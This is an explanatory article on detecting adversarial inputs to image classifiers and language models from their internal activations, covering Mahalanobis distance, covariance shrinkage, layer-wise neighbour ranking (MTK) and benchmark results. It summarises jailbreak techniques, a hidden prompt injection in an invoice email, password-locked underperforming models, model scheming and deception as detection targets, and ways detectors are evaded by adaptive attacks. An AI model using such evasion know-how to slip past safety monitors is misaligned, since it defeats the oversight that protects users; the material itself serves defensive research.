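# Topological and Geometric Signatures of Adversarial Inputs in Model Activations

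## What a detector can read from a model's activations

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, that represents the input at that stage. Anyone who runs the network can record its activations and check them for signs that the input is adversarial, meaning that someone built it to make the network err or misbehave. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a set of activations forms a point cloud. Researchers have measured the shape of such clouds with tools that range from plain distances to persistent homology, a technique from topology that records clusters and loops at different scales. They hope that adversarial inputs produce activations with distinctive geometry even when the inputs themselves look ordinary. The obvious alternative is the linear probe, a much simpler tool that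 takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold.

### One prompt, thousands of vectors

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, its embedding. The vectors then pass through the layers. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe a typical case: Gaperon-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add to the vector instead of replacing it:

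new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A prompt of 500 tokens therefore produces 16,000 activation vectors, or about 65 million numbers. Many detectors keep only the last token's vector at each layer, because a token in these models can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so only the last token has access to the whole prompt. The model also produces its next token from the last token's state, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out, so whatever determines whether the model refuses or answers should have reached that state by the final layer.

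The last vector can draw on earlier tokens, but it only has to help predict the next word, so a detail from 3,000 tokens earlier may not survive there in readable form. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two alternatives, in which a probe either scores every token and averages the scores or learns how much weight to give each token. Averaging is probably weak at detecting one malicious sentence in a long document, because that sentence contributes very little to the mean.

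The choice is easier for image classifiers because the last hidden layer, just before the class scores, produces a single vector for the whole image. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built an early detector on that vector. They expected the deeper layers to flatten the tangled regions that each class occupies in pixel space, which would make it easier to measure how far an input is from normal ones.

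### The inputs to detect

An input can produce unusual activations without being an attack. In *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) separate accidental anomalies, such as a photograph of something outside a classifier's training data, from inputs that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Deliberate anomalies are harder to find because the attacker has a reason to make the input look normal.

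The oldest kind of adversarial input is the perturbed image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes it as an ordinary example plus a small change in the worst possible direction. In the standard illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The same weakness exists outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed-limit signs.

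A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. Some jailbreaks make the model's training goals conflict, for instance by steering it to start its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". Others use a format that safety training barely covered. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a harmful request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

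In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case from the security company Barracuda in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a fake priority action, a change to a vendor's payment details.

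A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, or only when it is absent. Gaperon-8B's developers deliberately planted a harmless one that makes the model switch from English to French when the prompt contains a three-word Latin phrase. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) did the reverse, building models designed to underperform on test questions unless the prompt contains a password.

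These attacks have little in common, so it isn't obvious that one geometric signature should cover all of them. Pixel noise is meaningless to a person, a jailbreak may be fluent prose, and an injected instruction could be innocent if the user had typed it. The Latin phrase would have no special effect in another model.

### Why shape might matter

Almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static, and real photographs take up a tiny part of the space of possible images. Photographs also vary in a limited number of ways, such as pose and lighting, so we can picture them as lying on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. This surface is called a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions along it.

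Feinman and colleagues argue that an adversarial perturbation must push an image off the manifold. Moving along the manifold would change what the image shows, whereas the perturbation changes only the classifier's answer. A distance or density measure will detect the image if it lands far from the surface of the class it is now assigned, but may miss it if it lands right beside that surface, perhaps in a small pocket where the classifier's boundary bulges out.

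Measurements on images mostly agree with this account. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) projected adversarial images back onto the manifold and nearly always recovered the original picture, which means the attack had moved the images off the manifold at almost a right angle. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used synthetic images whose manifold is known exactly, and found that either confining the attack to the manifold or adding small perturbations to the training data cut the attack's effectiveness by over 90%. Both results concern pixels rather than the activations a detector reads, but *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) found that adversarial inputs also leave the manifold in hidden layers, most clearly in the deepest.

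An attack can fool a classifier without leaving the data manifold, although leaving it is easier. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used data that lie on a sphere and searched for errors only among points on its surface. A detector that looks for departures from the manifold would miss this kind of attack.

The argument applies less well to language models, because it requires a change that preserves meaning, and a jailbreak often succeeds because of its wording. Researchers also disagree about whether language models have a suitable manifold at all. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 22 for the activations of small models, inside spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) presents evidence against a manifold, using a new statistical test. Around a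 point on a smooth surface, the number of neighbours within radius *r* grows roughly as *r* to the power of the dimension, so a plot of log count against log radius is roughly a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A sudden change of slope is evidence against a smooth surface. All four language models in the study failed the test at many tokens. The test covered only embeddings, the vectors before any layer has acted, so it doesn't settle whether activations in later layers lie on a manifold, though the paper proves that under certain conditions the irregularities persist into the output.

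*Manifold Bandits* (2026) takes the middle position that a single smooth surface may not exist but small neighbourhoods are regular enough to use, which seems about right. Many detectors need only those neighbourhoods, but they also need attacks to occupy distinctive regions. *TERM* (2026) plotted jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B and found them scattered over several regions, some of which overlapped with harmless prompts. The plots are two-dimensional projections, which distort distances, so the overlap may be smaller in the full space. The assumption that normal inputs lie on the surface and attacks lie off it has decent support for image classifiers but is closer to a guess for language models.

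### Three kinds of cloud

Papers on this subject all speak of the geometry of activations, and they apply the phrase to three different objects.

| Cloud | What one point is | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | One earlier input | Does this new input sit where normal inputs sit? |
| Token cloud | One token of a single prompt | Is this prompt arranged unusually inside the model? |
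| Batch cloud | One prompt out of many | Does this group of prompts differ from that group? |

Zhang and colleagues store the last-token vectors of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts at every layer as a reference set, then rank these prompts by their distance from a new one. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, use the cloud of token vectors within each prompt, with most prompts 1,024 tokens long. Both methods give a result for a single prompt. Measuring the token cloud's shape requires no stored prompts, but the estimates become reliable only once the prompt reaches around 500 tokens.

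Results don't transfer from one kind of cloud to another. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of around 10 for the token cloud of a single prompt, against about 40 for a cloud of last tokens from many prompts. Effects can also reverse direction. Shuffling the words of a prompt raises the dimension of its token cloud, while earlier work found that shuffling lowers the dimension of the last-token cloud.

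Results from batch clouds are the easiest to misread. Fay and colleagues drew 64 subsamples of clean prompts and 64 of poisoned ones (prompts with an injected instruction), each with 4,096 prompts, and a classifier separated the two kinds perfectly. The classifier labeled whole clouds, each all clean or all poisoned, so the result demonstrates batch-level detection but does not show that anyone could catch a single poisoned prompt.

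A score that is nearly useless on single prompts can still separate large batches reliably. Suppose the score follows a bell curve and averages a tenth of a standard deviation higher for attacks than for harmless prompts. A random attack then outscores a random harmless prompt only about 53% of the time. Averaging the score over 4,096 independent prompts shrinks the random variation by a factor of 64, so the same gap becomes 6.4 standard deviations wide and the two kinds of batch hardly ever overlap. Persistent homology is more complicated than an average, but it also pools weak evidence from many points, and a single point has no loops to count. This difference between batches and single prompts matters when someone cites a batch result as evidence for a filter. It is not a criticism of Fay and colleagues, whose stated aim is to interpret what attacks do to a model.

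### How to score a detector

The linear probe is the standard baseline for all these methods. For an activation with values *h*₁ to *h*₄₀₉₆, it computes *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆ and flags the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. It learns its weights from labelled examples, usually by logistic regression. Probes take little compute, judge one input at a time and detect many attacks well. But a probe measures only the direction it learned in training, so it can miss a signal that lies in another direction. When Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English, the probes labelled the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, although the signal that would produce French was already there.

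Any detector that outputs a score needs a threshold, which determines the share of attacks it flags (the true positive rate) and the share of harmless inputs it flags (the false positive rate). Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless input. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at low false positive rates. For example, if 5% of harmless inputs score above every attack and the rest score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.95, but the detector catches no attacks at any false positive rate under 5%.

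The false positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the researchers chose. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that its jailbreak signal weakened when the harmless test prompts were borderline requests, such as "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials," instead of routine ones. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. A detector for public use will have to classify many such requests.

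The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common attacks are. Zhang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 95% at a false positive rate of 5%, on test sets with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. In such a set, 95% of the flagged prompts are attacks. If only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 prompts include 100 attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, or 4,995, so only about 2% of the 5,090 flagged prompts are attacks. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1% with no loss of detection. The 5% detector could still serve as a first filter ahead of a slower check, since a flag raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 54. If it blocked prompts by itself, it would refuse one harmless request in twenty. Rarity is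 also a problem for batch methods, because at this rate a random batch of 4,096 prompts contains only about four attacks, rather than consisting entirely of attacks.

All these figures describe some particular set of attacks. A fixed attack is one that its maker prepared without regard to the detector. A detector-aware attack, or adaptive attack, is one that its maker adapted to the detector, and it is usually much harder to catch. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the attacker has full access to the model and the detector, and searches for a prompt that minimises

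(1 − λ) × (jailbreak loss) + λ × (evasion loss)

where the jailbreak loss is low when the model is likely to comply, the evasion loss is low when the detector's score looks harmless, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker has to succeed at both. If the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, is 80% before detection and the detector catches 95% of attempts, about 4% get through. If adaptation pushes the detection rate to zero without weakening the jailbreak, all 80% do.

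## Distance from normal activations

The simplest geometric test stores the activations of many normal inputs and flags a new input if its activation is too far from them. It works on one input at a time and, in its basic form, needs no examples of attacks. Deciding what counts as too far is difficult because activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The same distance may therefore be normal in one direction and extremely unusual in another.

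### Measuring distance in units of spread

Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It needs two things from the normal activations: their mean μ, and their covariance matrix Σ, a table that holds the variance of each number and the extent to which each pair of numbers varies together. The squared distance of a new activation *x* is

*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Using the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ in the distance formula divides the displacement along each axis of the cloud by the standard deviation along that axis.

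Suppose an activation has only two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The cloud is then a narrow ellipse along the diagonal, and the formula becomes

*d*² = (*x*₁² + *x*₂² − 1.8*x*₁*x*₂) / 0.19

For the point (2, 2) this gives 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2, so the distance is about 2.1. For (1, −1) it gives 3.8 / 0.19 = 20, so the distance is about 4.5. The second point is much more anomalous, even though its ordinary distance from the centre is only half that of the first (1.4 against 2.8). Each of its coordinates is not unusual by itself, but they have opposite signs, and in normal activations the two coordinates nearly always rise and fall together.

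If the normal activations follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, as *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) points out. In two dimensions, about 12% of normal points then lie at least as far out as (2, 2), and about 1 in 22,000 lie at least as far out as (1, −1). Real activations are only roughly Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold from the distances of normal inputs not used in the fit.

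In high dimensions, Mahalanobis distance can miss a large shift in a single direction. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the squared distance of a normal point averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Normal points therefore sit around 64 units from the mean, which is consistent with the typical distances of 50 to 100 that *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports for language models. An attack that shifts the activation by four standard deviations in one direction adds only 16 to the squared distance on average, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A linear probe trained on that direction would catch the attack easily. For Mahalanobis distance to detect it, the shift would have to be about 13 standard deviations, or the attack would have to disturb many directions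 at once.

### Too few samples for the covariance

A covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and researchers often have only hundreds or thousands of prompts to estimate them from. A sample of 800 activations spans at most 799 directions around its mean, just as two points in a plane define a line and give no information about spread to either side of it. In the other 3,297 directions, the estimated variance is exactly zero, so the distance formula divides by zero.

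*Igeood* (2022) describes a workaround for image classifiers that uses a pseudo-inverse to leave out of the sum any direction in which the normal samples don't vary. This makes the distance computable, but the detector then ignores movement in those directions, which is where an attack that leaves the manifold should go.

The problem remains until the samples far outnumber the dimensions. If the true variance is 1 in each of 4,096 directions and the estimate uses 8,192 samples, random matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9. Since the formula divides by these estimates, directions that happened to have low variance in the sample dominate the score.

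Shrinkage pulls the estimate towards a plain sphere:

Σ(shrunk) = (1 − α) Σ(estimated) + α*v*I

Here *v* is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the matrix is unchanged, and at α = 1 the distance is ordinary distance in rescaled units. With α = 0.1 and *v* = 1, a direction with an estimated variance of 0 gets a variance of 0.1, and one with an estimate of 0.09 gets about 0.18. The Ledoit–Wolf method, a common choice, sets α from the data to minimise the expected error of the matrix.

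Reducing the number of dimensions first also helps, though detection can still suffer when there are too few samples. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) present Representation Trajectory Verification, a detector that applies Mahalanobis distance to 15 numbers per prompt, derived from the refusal direction. Even with shrinkage, it caught 79% of prompts from one attack when calibrated on 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts, compared with at least 97% when calibrated on 20 or more of each.

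### Image classifiers

An image classifier's normal activations form a separate cluster for each class, and the average of the cat and truck clusters may lie where no normal image does. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore fitted a separate mean for each class, with one shared covariance matrix. The shared matrix is easier to estimate because it pools samples from all classes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) also gives a theoretical motive for sharing it. If classes are Gaussian with a common covariance, the resulting class probabilities have the same form as a neural classifier's output. That makes Gaussian activations a natural guess for the last hidden layer, but other distributions are compatible with the same output.

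At each layer, Lee and colleagues' detector finds the class mean nearest to the activation in Mahalanobis distance. It then changes the image's pixels slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, and measures the distance again. This is meant to separate normal from anomalous inputs more widely. Finally, it takes a weighted sum of the scores from all layers, with weights fitted by logistic regression on labelled normal and anomalous inputs.

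Because the last step fits a regression to labelled anomalies, the detector is less purely geometric than the formula suggests, and Bulusu and colleagues class it as a supervised method. If those anomalies all disturb the deepest layers, the regression will give those layers the most weight, and a new attack that shows up mainly in earlier layers may get a low score.

Nearest-neighbour detectors score an input by its distance to the closest stored activations, or to the *k*-th closest, without assuming that each cloud is an ellipse. If normal activations formed a ring, a test based on the mean would rate the empty centre as most normal, while a nearest-neighbour test would flag it. The density estimate that Feinman and colleagues used in 2017 is similar, since stored points near the input contribute most to its score.

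Bulusu and colleagues describe a variant called the trust score, which divides the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class. A ratio below 1 means the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one. The method first discards outliers from each class, so that one stray training image can't make a wrong prediction look trustworthy. It identified misclassified inputs well in low and medium dimensions, but in high dimensions it did no better than the classifier's own confidence. That is discouraging for language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

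### Language models

A chat model has no fixed list of classes, so distance is usually measured from a single set of activations from harmless prompts or conversations. Early results were mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested several outlier detectors on language-model activations, including Mahalanobis distance, and none worked across all models and tasks.

Feng and colleagues ran a broader test with a benchmark called MOOD. Commercial safety classifiers have already seen most known attacks, so it is hard to find one that is really new to them. The study got round this by training its own classifiers, or guard models, on about 85,000 conversations from which the researchers had excluded seven kinds of failure. One was jailbreaks, and the others were bad behaviour by the model itself, such as lying about a failed tool call. The distance detector used the guard model's last-token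 activation at the final layer, with a Gaussian fitted to the safe training conversations. The combined score was

guard score + λ × distance

where λ was the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The table gives the true positive rates for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, at a false positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations.

| Failure absent from training | Guard model alone | Guard model plus Mahalanobis distance |
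|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Average | 31.3% | 38.1% |

Detection improved most for jailbreaks, and across six base models the average gain ranged from about 3 to 9 percentage points. The improvement is modest and depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding distance raised average detection by about one point, though that average also includes familiar unsafe conversations. Adding both distance and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, brought average detection for the seven failures to 39.2% at a 1% false positive rate.

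The gain also depended on which model's activations the detector read. When Feng and colleagues measured distance in the original pretrained model instead of the trained guard model, the average rose by about one point at most. The useful geometry therefore seems to come largely from supervised safety training. The same training may explain the failures on code and tool use, because a network can discard distinctions that its training task never required. If a guard model's training never required it to tell secure code from insecure code, its activations for insecure code may not be far from normal ones.

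MAAD, a benchmark by the same four researchers, appears to be an earlier version of MOOD. According to Derya and Sunar, it also covers seven kinds of failure, and Mahalanobis distance was its strongest baseline overall.

### Rare but harmless prompts

Mahalanobis distance does not measure harm. A harmless prompt can score high if it is in an uncommon language or about an obscure subject, because either can shift the activation in many directions at once. Feng and colleagues tested this by machine-translating harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4% when Mahalanobis distance was added.

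The stated 1% false positive rate applied only to conversations like those in the training set. If one harmless conversation in 50 were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the overall rate would be almost 3%, and most of the false positives would come from speakers of the unfamiliar language.

Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set cut the rate to 7.6% without changing the average detection of unsafe conversations. The extra points stretch the estimated cloud towards Swahili, so the detector treats that direction as normal. But this fix requires someone to notice each neglected group and collect samples from it. Stretching the cloud could also make the detector miss harmful requests in Swahili, which the benchmark did not test.

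Another remedy is to measure distance from attacks as well as from normal inputs. Hua and colleagues introduced Representational Contrastive Scoring in 2025 for models that take both images and text. It uses activations from a single layer that matters for safety. As Derya and Sunar describe it, the method compares an input's Mahalanobis distance from harmless examples with its distance from malicious ones. Hua and colleagues reported better results than JailDAM, a detector that learns to reconstruct harmless inputs and flags any input it reconstructs badly.

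The comparison helps avoid flagging prompts that are unusual but harmless. For example, suppose the harmless mean is at (0, 0) and the malicious mean is at (4, 0), with a variance of 1 in both directions. A harmless prompt at (0, 10) has a squared distance of 100 from the harmless mean, so a one-sided detector flags it. Its squared distance from the malicious mean is 116, so the contrastive score classifies it as harmless. The prompt's unusual second coordinate adds 100 to both squared distances, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

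The drawback is that the detector needs malicious examples and may misjudge an attack that resembles neither group. It is also close to a linear probe. If the two clouds share one covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel, and the difference between the two squared distances is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant.

### Jailbreaks from an unseen source

Attackers keep inventing methods, so defenders also want to know when a new one appears. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a stream of attack prompts lies from known attacks, instead of from harmless prompts, the usual reference set.

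The detector first compresses the activations to at most 32 dimensions, then fits a mean and a Ledoit–Wolf covariance for each known attack method. It converts a new prompt's distance from each method into a p-value, roughly the share of that method's own calibration prompts that lie at least as far out. With 99 calibration prompts, a new prompt farther out than all of them gets a p-value of 1/100. The detector then averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts. This value is about 0.7 for a typical prompt and 4.6 for one with a p-value of 1/100. The detector raises an alarm when the averages for all known methods stay above a threshold for three consecutive steps. Because every known method must fit badly, an attacker who switches between two of them usually doesn't set off the alarm.

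The experiments covered eleven attack methods and four models, with one method held out at a time. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unseen method halfway through. The ten-prompt detector detected 45.8% of these switches, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. Across the eleven methods, detection correlated at 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known method. This correlation is partly expected, because the same distances trigger the alarm, but it means a new attack can go undetected if it resembles even one known method.

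Qian and colleagues also replayed streams containing 1,729 successful attacks on Llama 2 7B. The trajectory-based detector of Zhang and colleagues blocked 39.7% by itself. Adding the ten-prompt monitor raised this to 47.1%, and the cumulative one to 49.7%, assuming that sending a prompt for stricter review stops the harmful reply. The ten-prompt monitor sent an extra 8% of the prompts in these streams to review, and the cumulative monitor an extra 11%.

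These results are for sequences of prompts, so they are little evidence that the monitor can catch a single attack. The streams also contained only attacks. A run of harmless prompts would probably also lie far from every known attack and set off the same alarm, so the monitor would need a separate filter to pick out the attacks first.

### Do attacks leave the manifold?

All one-sided distance detectors rely on attacks being far from normal data. There is good evidence that ordinary perturbed images are, both in pixel space and in hidden layers. The improved detection of jailbreaks in MOOD suggests that many jailbreaks are too, at least in a guard model's activations.

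However, adversarial images can also lie on the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* constructed such images by searching over the inputs of an image-generating model instead of over pixels. The results are plausible pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The paper treats them as ordinary generalisation errors, of the kind a large enough test set would contain anyway. If that is right, there may be nothing abnormal for a detector to find.

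The dimpled-manifold account, which Adi Shamir and colleagues proposed in 2021, raises a different problem because it implies that attacks leave the image manifold but stay very close to it. It holds that training first places the classifier's decision boundary almost along the manifold, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image falls on the correct side. A very short step perpendicular to the manifold is then enough to cross the boundary.

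In principle, Mahalanobis distance is well suited to such small departures because it magnifies movement in directions where normal inputs barely vary. But shrinkage, which stabilises the covariance estimate, can hide an attack by reducing this magnification. Suppose the normal standard deviation off the surface is 0.01 and an attack moves the point by 0.1, or ten standard deviations. With α = 0.1 and an average variance of 1, shrinkage raises the standard deviation in that direction to about 0.32, so the same attack moves the point by only a third of a standard deviation. Deeper layers may help, since a perturbation has to grow as it passes through the network to change the answer. By then, though, the activation may have moved into the normal region of the wrong class.

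For language models, the clearest counter-evidence comes from fluent jailbreaks. In the PAIR attack, one language model rewrites a harmful request in natural prose until another complies. Derya and Sunar's detector caught only 58% of PAIR prompts, although it caught every prompt from five of the nine standard attack types they tried. They attribute the misses to PAIR prompts lying close to harmless ones in the 15 numbers the detector uses, so the result doesn't prove that the full activations are equally close. Still, PAIR isn't designed to evade distance detectors, and an attacker who is trying to evade one can steer activations back towards normal ones.

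## How an input's neighbours and directions change across layers

An attacker who makes an activation look normal at one layer may not have made it look normal at the others. A jailbreak has to convey a harmful request and still leave the model in a state where it answers, so its activations may resemble those of harmful prompts at some layers and those of harmless prompts at others. A detector that records many layers could detect this change even if the final state looks normal.

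The idea comes from work on backdoors in image classifiers. In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that detectors fail when they assume normal and malicious inputs can be separated by distance. They instead followed an input's neighbours from layer to layer. According to *TED++* (2025), a normal image stays among images of its own class, while an image with a backdoor trigger starts near a normal class and moves towards the attacker's target class in deeper layers. "Topological" here refers only to which inputs are near each other, and the method doesn't count loops. Two of the researchers, Shengshan Hu and Leo Yu Zhang, later worked on the jailbreak detector Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK; Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

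### Ranking a bank of prompts at every layer

MTK compares each new prompt with its bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At every layer, it measures the ordinary distance from the new prompt's last-token vector to all 1,600 stored vectors and sorts them from nearest to farthest. It then finds the ten nearest harmless prompts and averages their positions in the sorted list.

If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, their average rank is (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5, the lowest possible value. Each malicious prompt that is nearer than the ten nearest harmless ones adds 1 to the average, so 100 of them would give 105.5. A model with 32 layers produces a sequence of 32 such averages.

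In the last step, Zhang and colleagues train an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, on only the sequences of harmless prompts. The forest has 500 random trees. Each tree splits the harmless sequences into two groups at a random value for a randomly chosen layer, then keeps splitting the groups in the same way. Sequences with unusual values end up alone after a few splits. A new prompt goes through the same splits and gets a high anomaly score if it quickly reaches a part of the tree that holds few harmless sequences.

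A small example shows what the ranking captures. Suppose the bank has three harmless prompts (H1 to H3) and three malicious ones (M1 to M3), the model has four layers, and the detector averages the ranks of the two nearest harmless prompts instead of ten. A jailbreak might produce these rankings:

| Layer | Bank from nearest to farthest | Ranks of the two nearest harmless prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
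| 1 | H1, M1, H2, M2, H3, M3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 | M1, M2, H1, M3, H2, H3 | 3 and 5 | 4 |
| 3 | M2, M1, M3, H1, H2, H3 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | H2, H1, M1, H3, M2, M3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |

The jailbreak's sequence is (2, 4, 4.5, 1.5). A harmless prompt might give (1.5, 2, 1.5, 1.5), and an undisguised harmful request (2, 4, 4.5, 4.5). The jailbreak scores well above the harmless prompt at layers 2 and 3, but the two have the same score at layer 4, so a detector that used only layer 4 would miss the attack.

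The pattern is less regular in real models. Zhang and colleagues studied AutoDAN, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable jailbreak prompts. They found little separation in roughly the first ten layers. The AutoDAN prompts' activations then moved towards those of malicious prompts around layers 16 to 20, and towards those of harmless prompts after about layer 22. Some crossed back and forth several times.

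Using ranks also changes which prompts look anomalous. Mahalanobis distance flagged almost all the harmless Swahili conversations in the MOOD benchmark because they were far from the stored English ones. Under MTK, a prompt far from everything in the bank can still get a low rank if its nearest neighbours there are harmless. But an attack unlike anything in the bank may get an unremarkable rank too. MTK needs malicious prompts even though its forest never trains on their sequences, because without them every prompt would score 5.5 at every layer.

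### Results on ten attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared MTK with seven other detectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, using ten attacks on each model. MTK had the best AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack, and the second best in six more. Its average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.923 to 0.953. The next best detector overall was SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model to judge whether the prompt is harmful. Its average AUROC was about 0.85.

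MTK was also more consistent than the others. Its lowest AUROC was 0.835, while several competitors did well on one attack and very badly on another. The oddest failure was that of HSF, a small neural classifier that uses activations from the last layer. Its AUROC against one attack on Llama 3 8B was 0.002, which means it ranked nearly every attack as safer than nearly every harmless prompt. Reversing its score would have made it almost perfect, so the attack was easy to tell apart from harmless prompts, but it had moved the activations in the direction HSF scores as safe. An outlier detector can catch this kind of overshoot because it flags prompts that are unusual in any direction.

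The comparison leaves out methods that need jailbreak examples for calibration, such as a probe trained on known jailbreaks. One of the ten attacks translates harmful requests into Zulu. MTK's AUROC against it was 0.91 to 0.95, but the harmless test set had no matching group of Zulu prompts, so part of that score could reflect the language.

MTK performs less well at low false positive rates than we would expect from its AUROC. The main single-model test used GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that appends tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping them to make a compliant reply more likely. The table compares how many of these jailbreaks MTK and HiddenDetect caught as the threshold became stricter. HiddenDetect measures how closely the last token's activations align with a refusal vector.

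| False positive rate | MTK | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 88% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% |

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only about one flag in six would be correct even at the 0.1% false-positive setting. The 19% detection rate at that setting is rough, because a 0.1% rate amounts to half a prompt in the 500 harmless prompts each test used.

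MTK also works on models that take both images and text, once the bank contains image-and-text pairs. Its average AUROC was 0.940 on LLaVA, only slightly above HiddenDetect's 0.928, and 0.924 on Qwen-VL.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

A detector that reacts to alarming words will block harmless questions such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" To test for this, Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested it on prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals. MTK's bank already included some OR-Bench prompts, so they also retrained the other detectors with OR-Bench prompts labelled as harmless.

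| Detector | What it uses | GCG jailbreaks caught | OR-Bench prompts flagged | Caught / flagged after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Neighbour ranks at all layers | 95% | 2% | Already included |
| SmoothLLM | Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 95% | 4% | 81% / 2% |
| SelfDefend | A second language model's verdict | 99% | 55% | 99% / 26% |
| GradCuff | Size of the gradient of a refusal score | 90% | 12% | 85% / 8% |
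| HiddenDetect | Alignment with a refusal vector | 83% | 6% | 80% / 4% |
| SaP | Learned boundaries around safe activations | 73% | 3% | 41% / 1% |
| GradSafe | Similarity to gradients from unsafe prompts | 71% | 9% | 67% / 8% |
| HSF | Classifier on last-layer activations | 38% | 32% | 23% / 27% |

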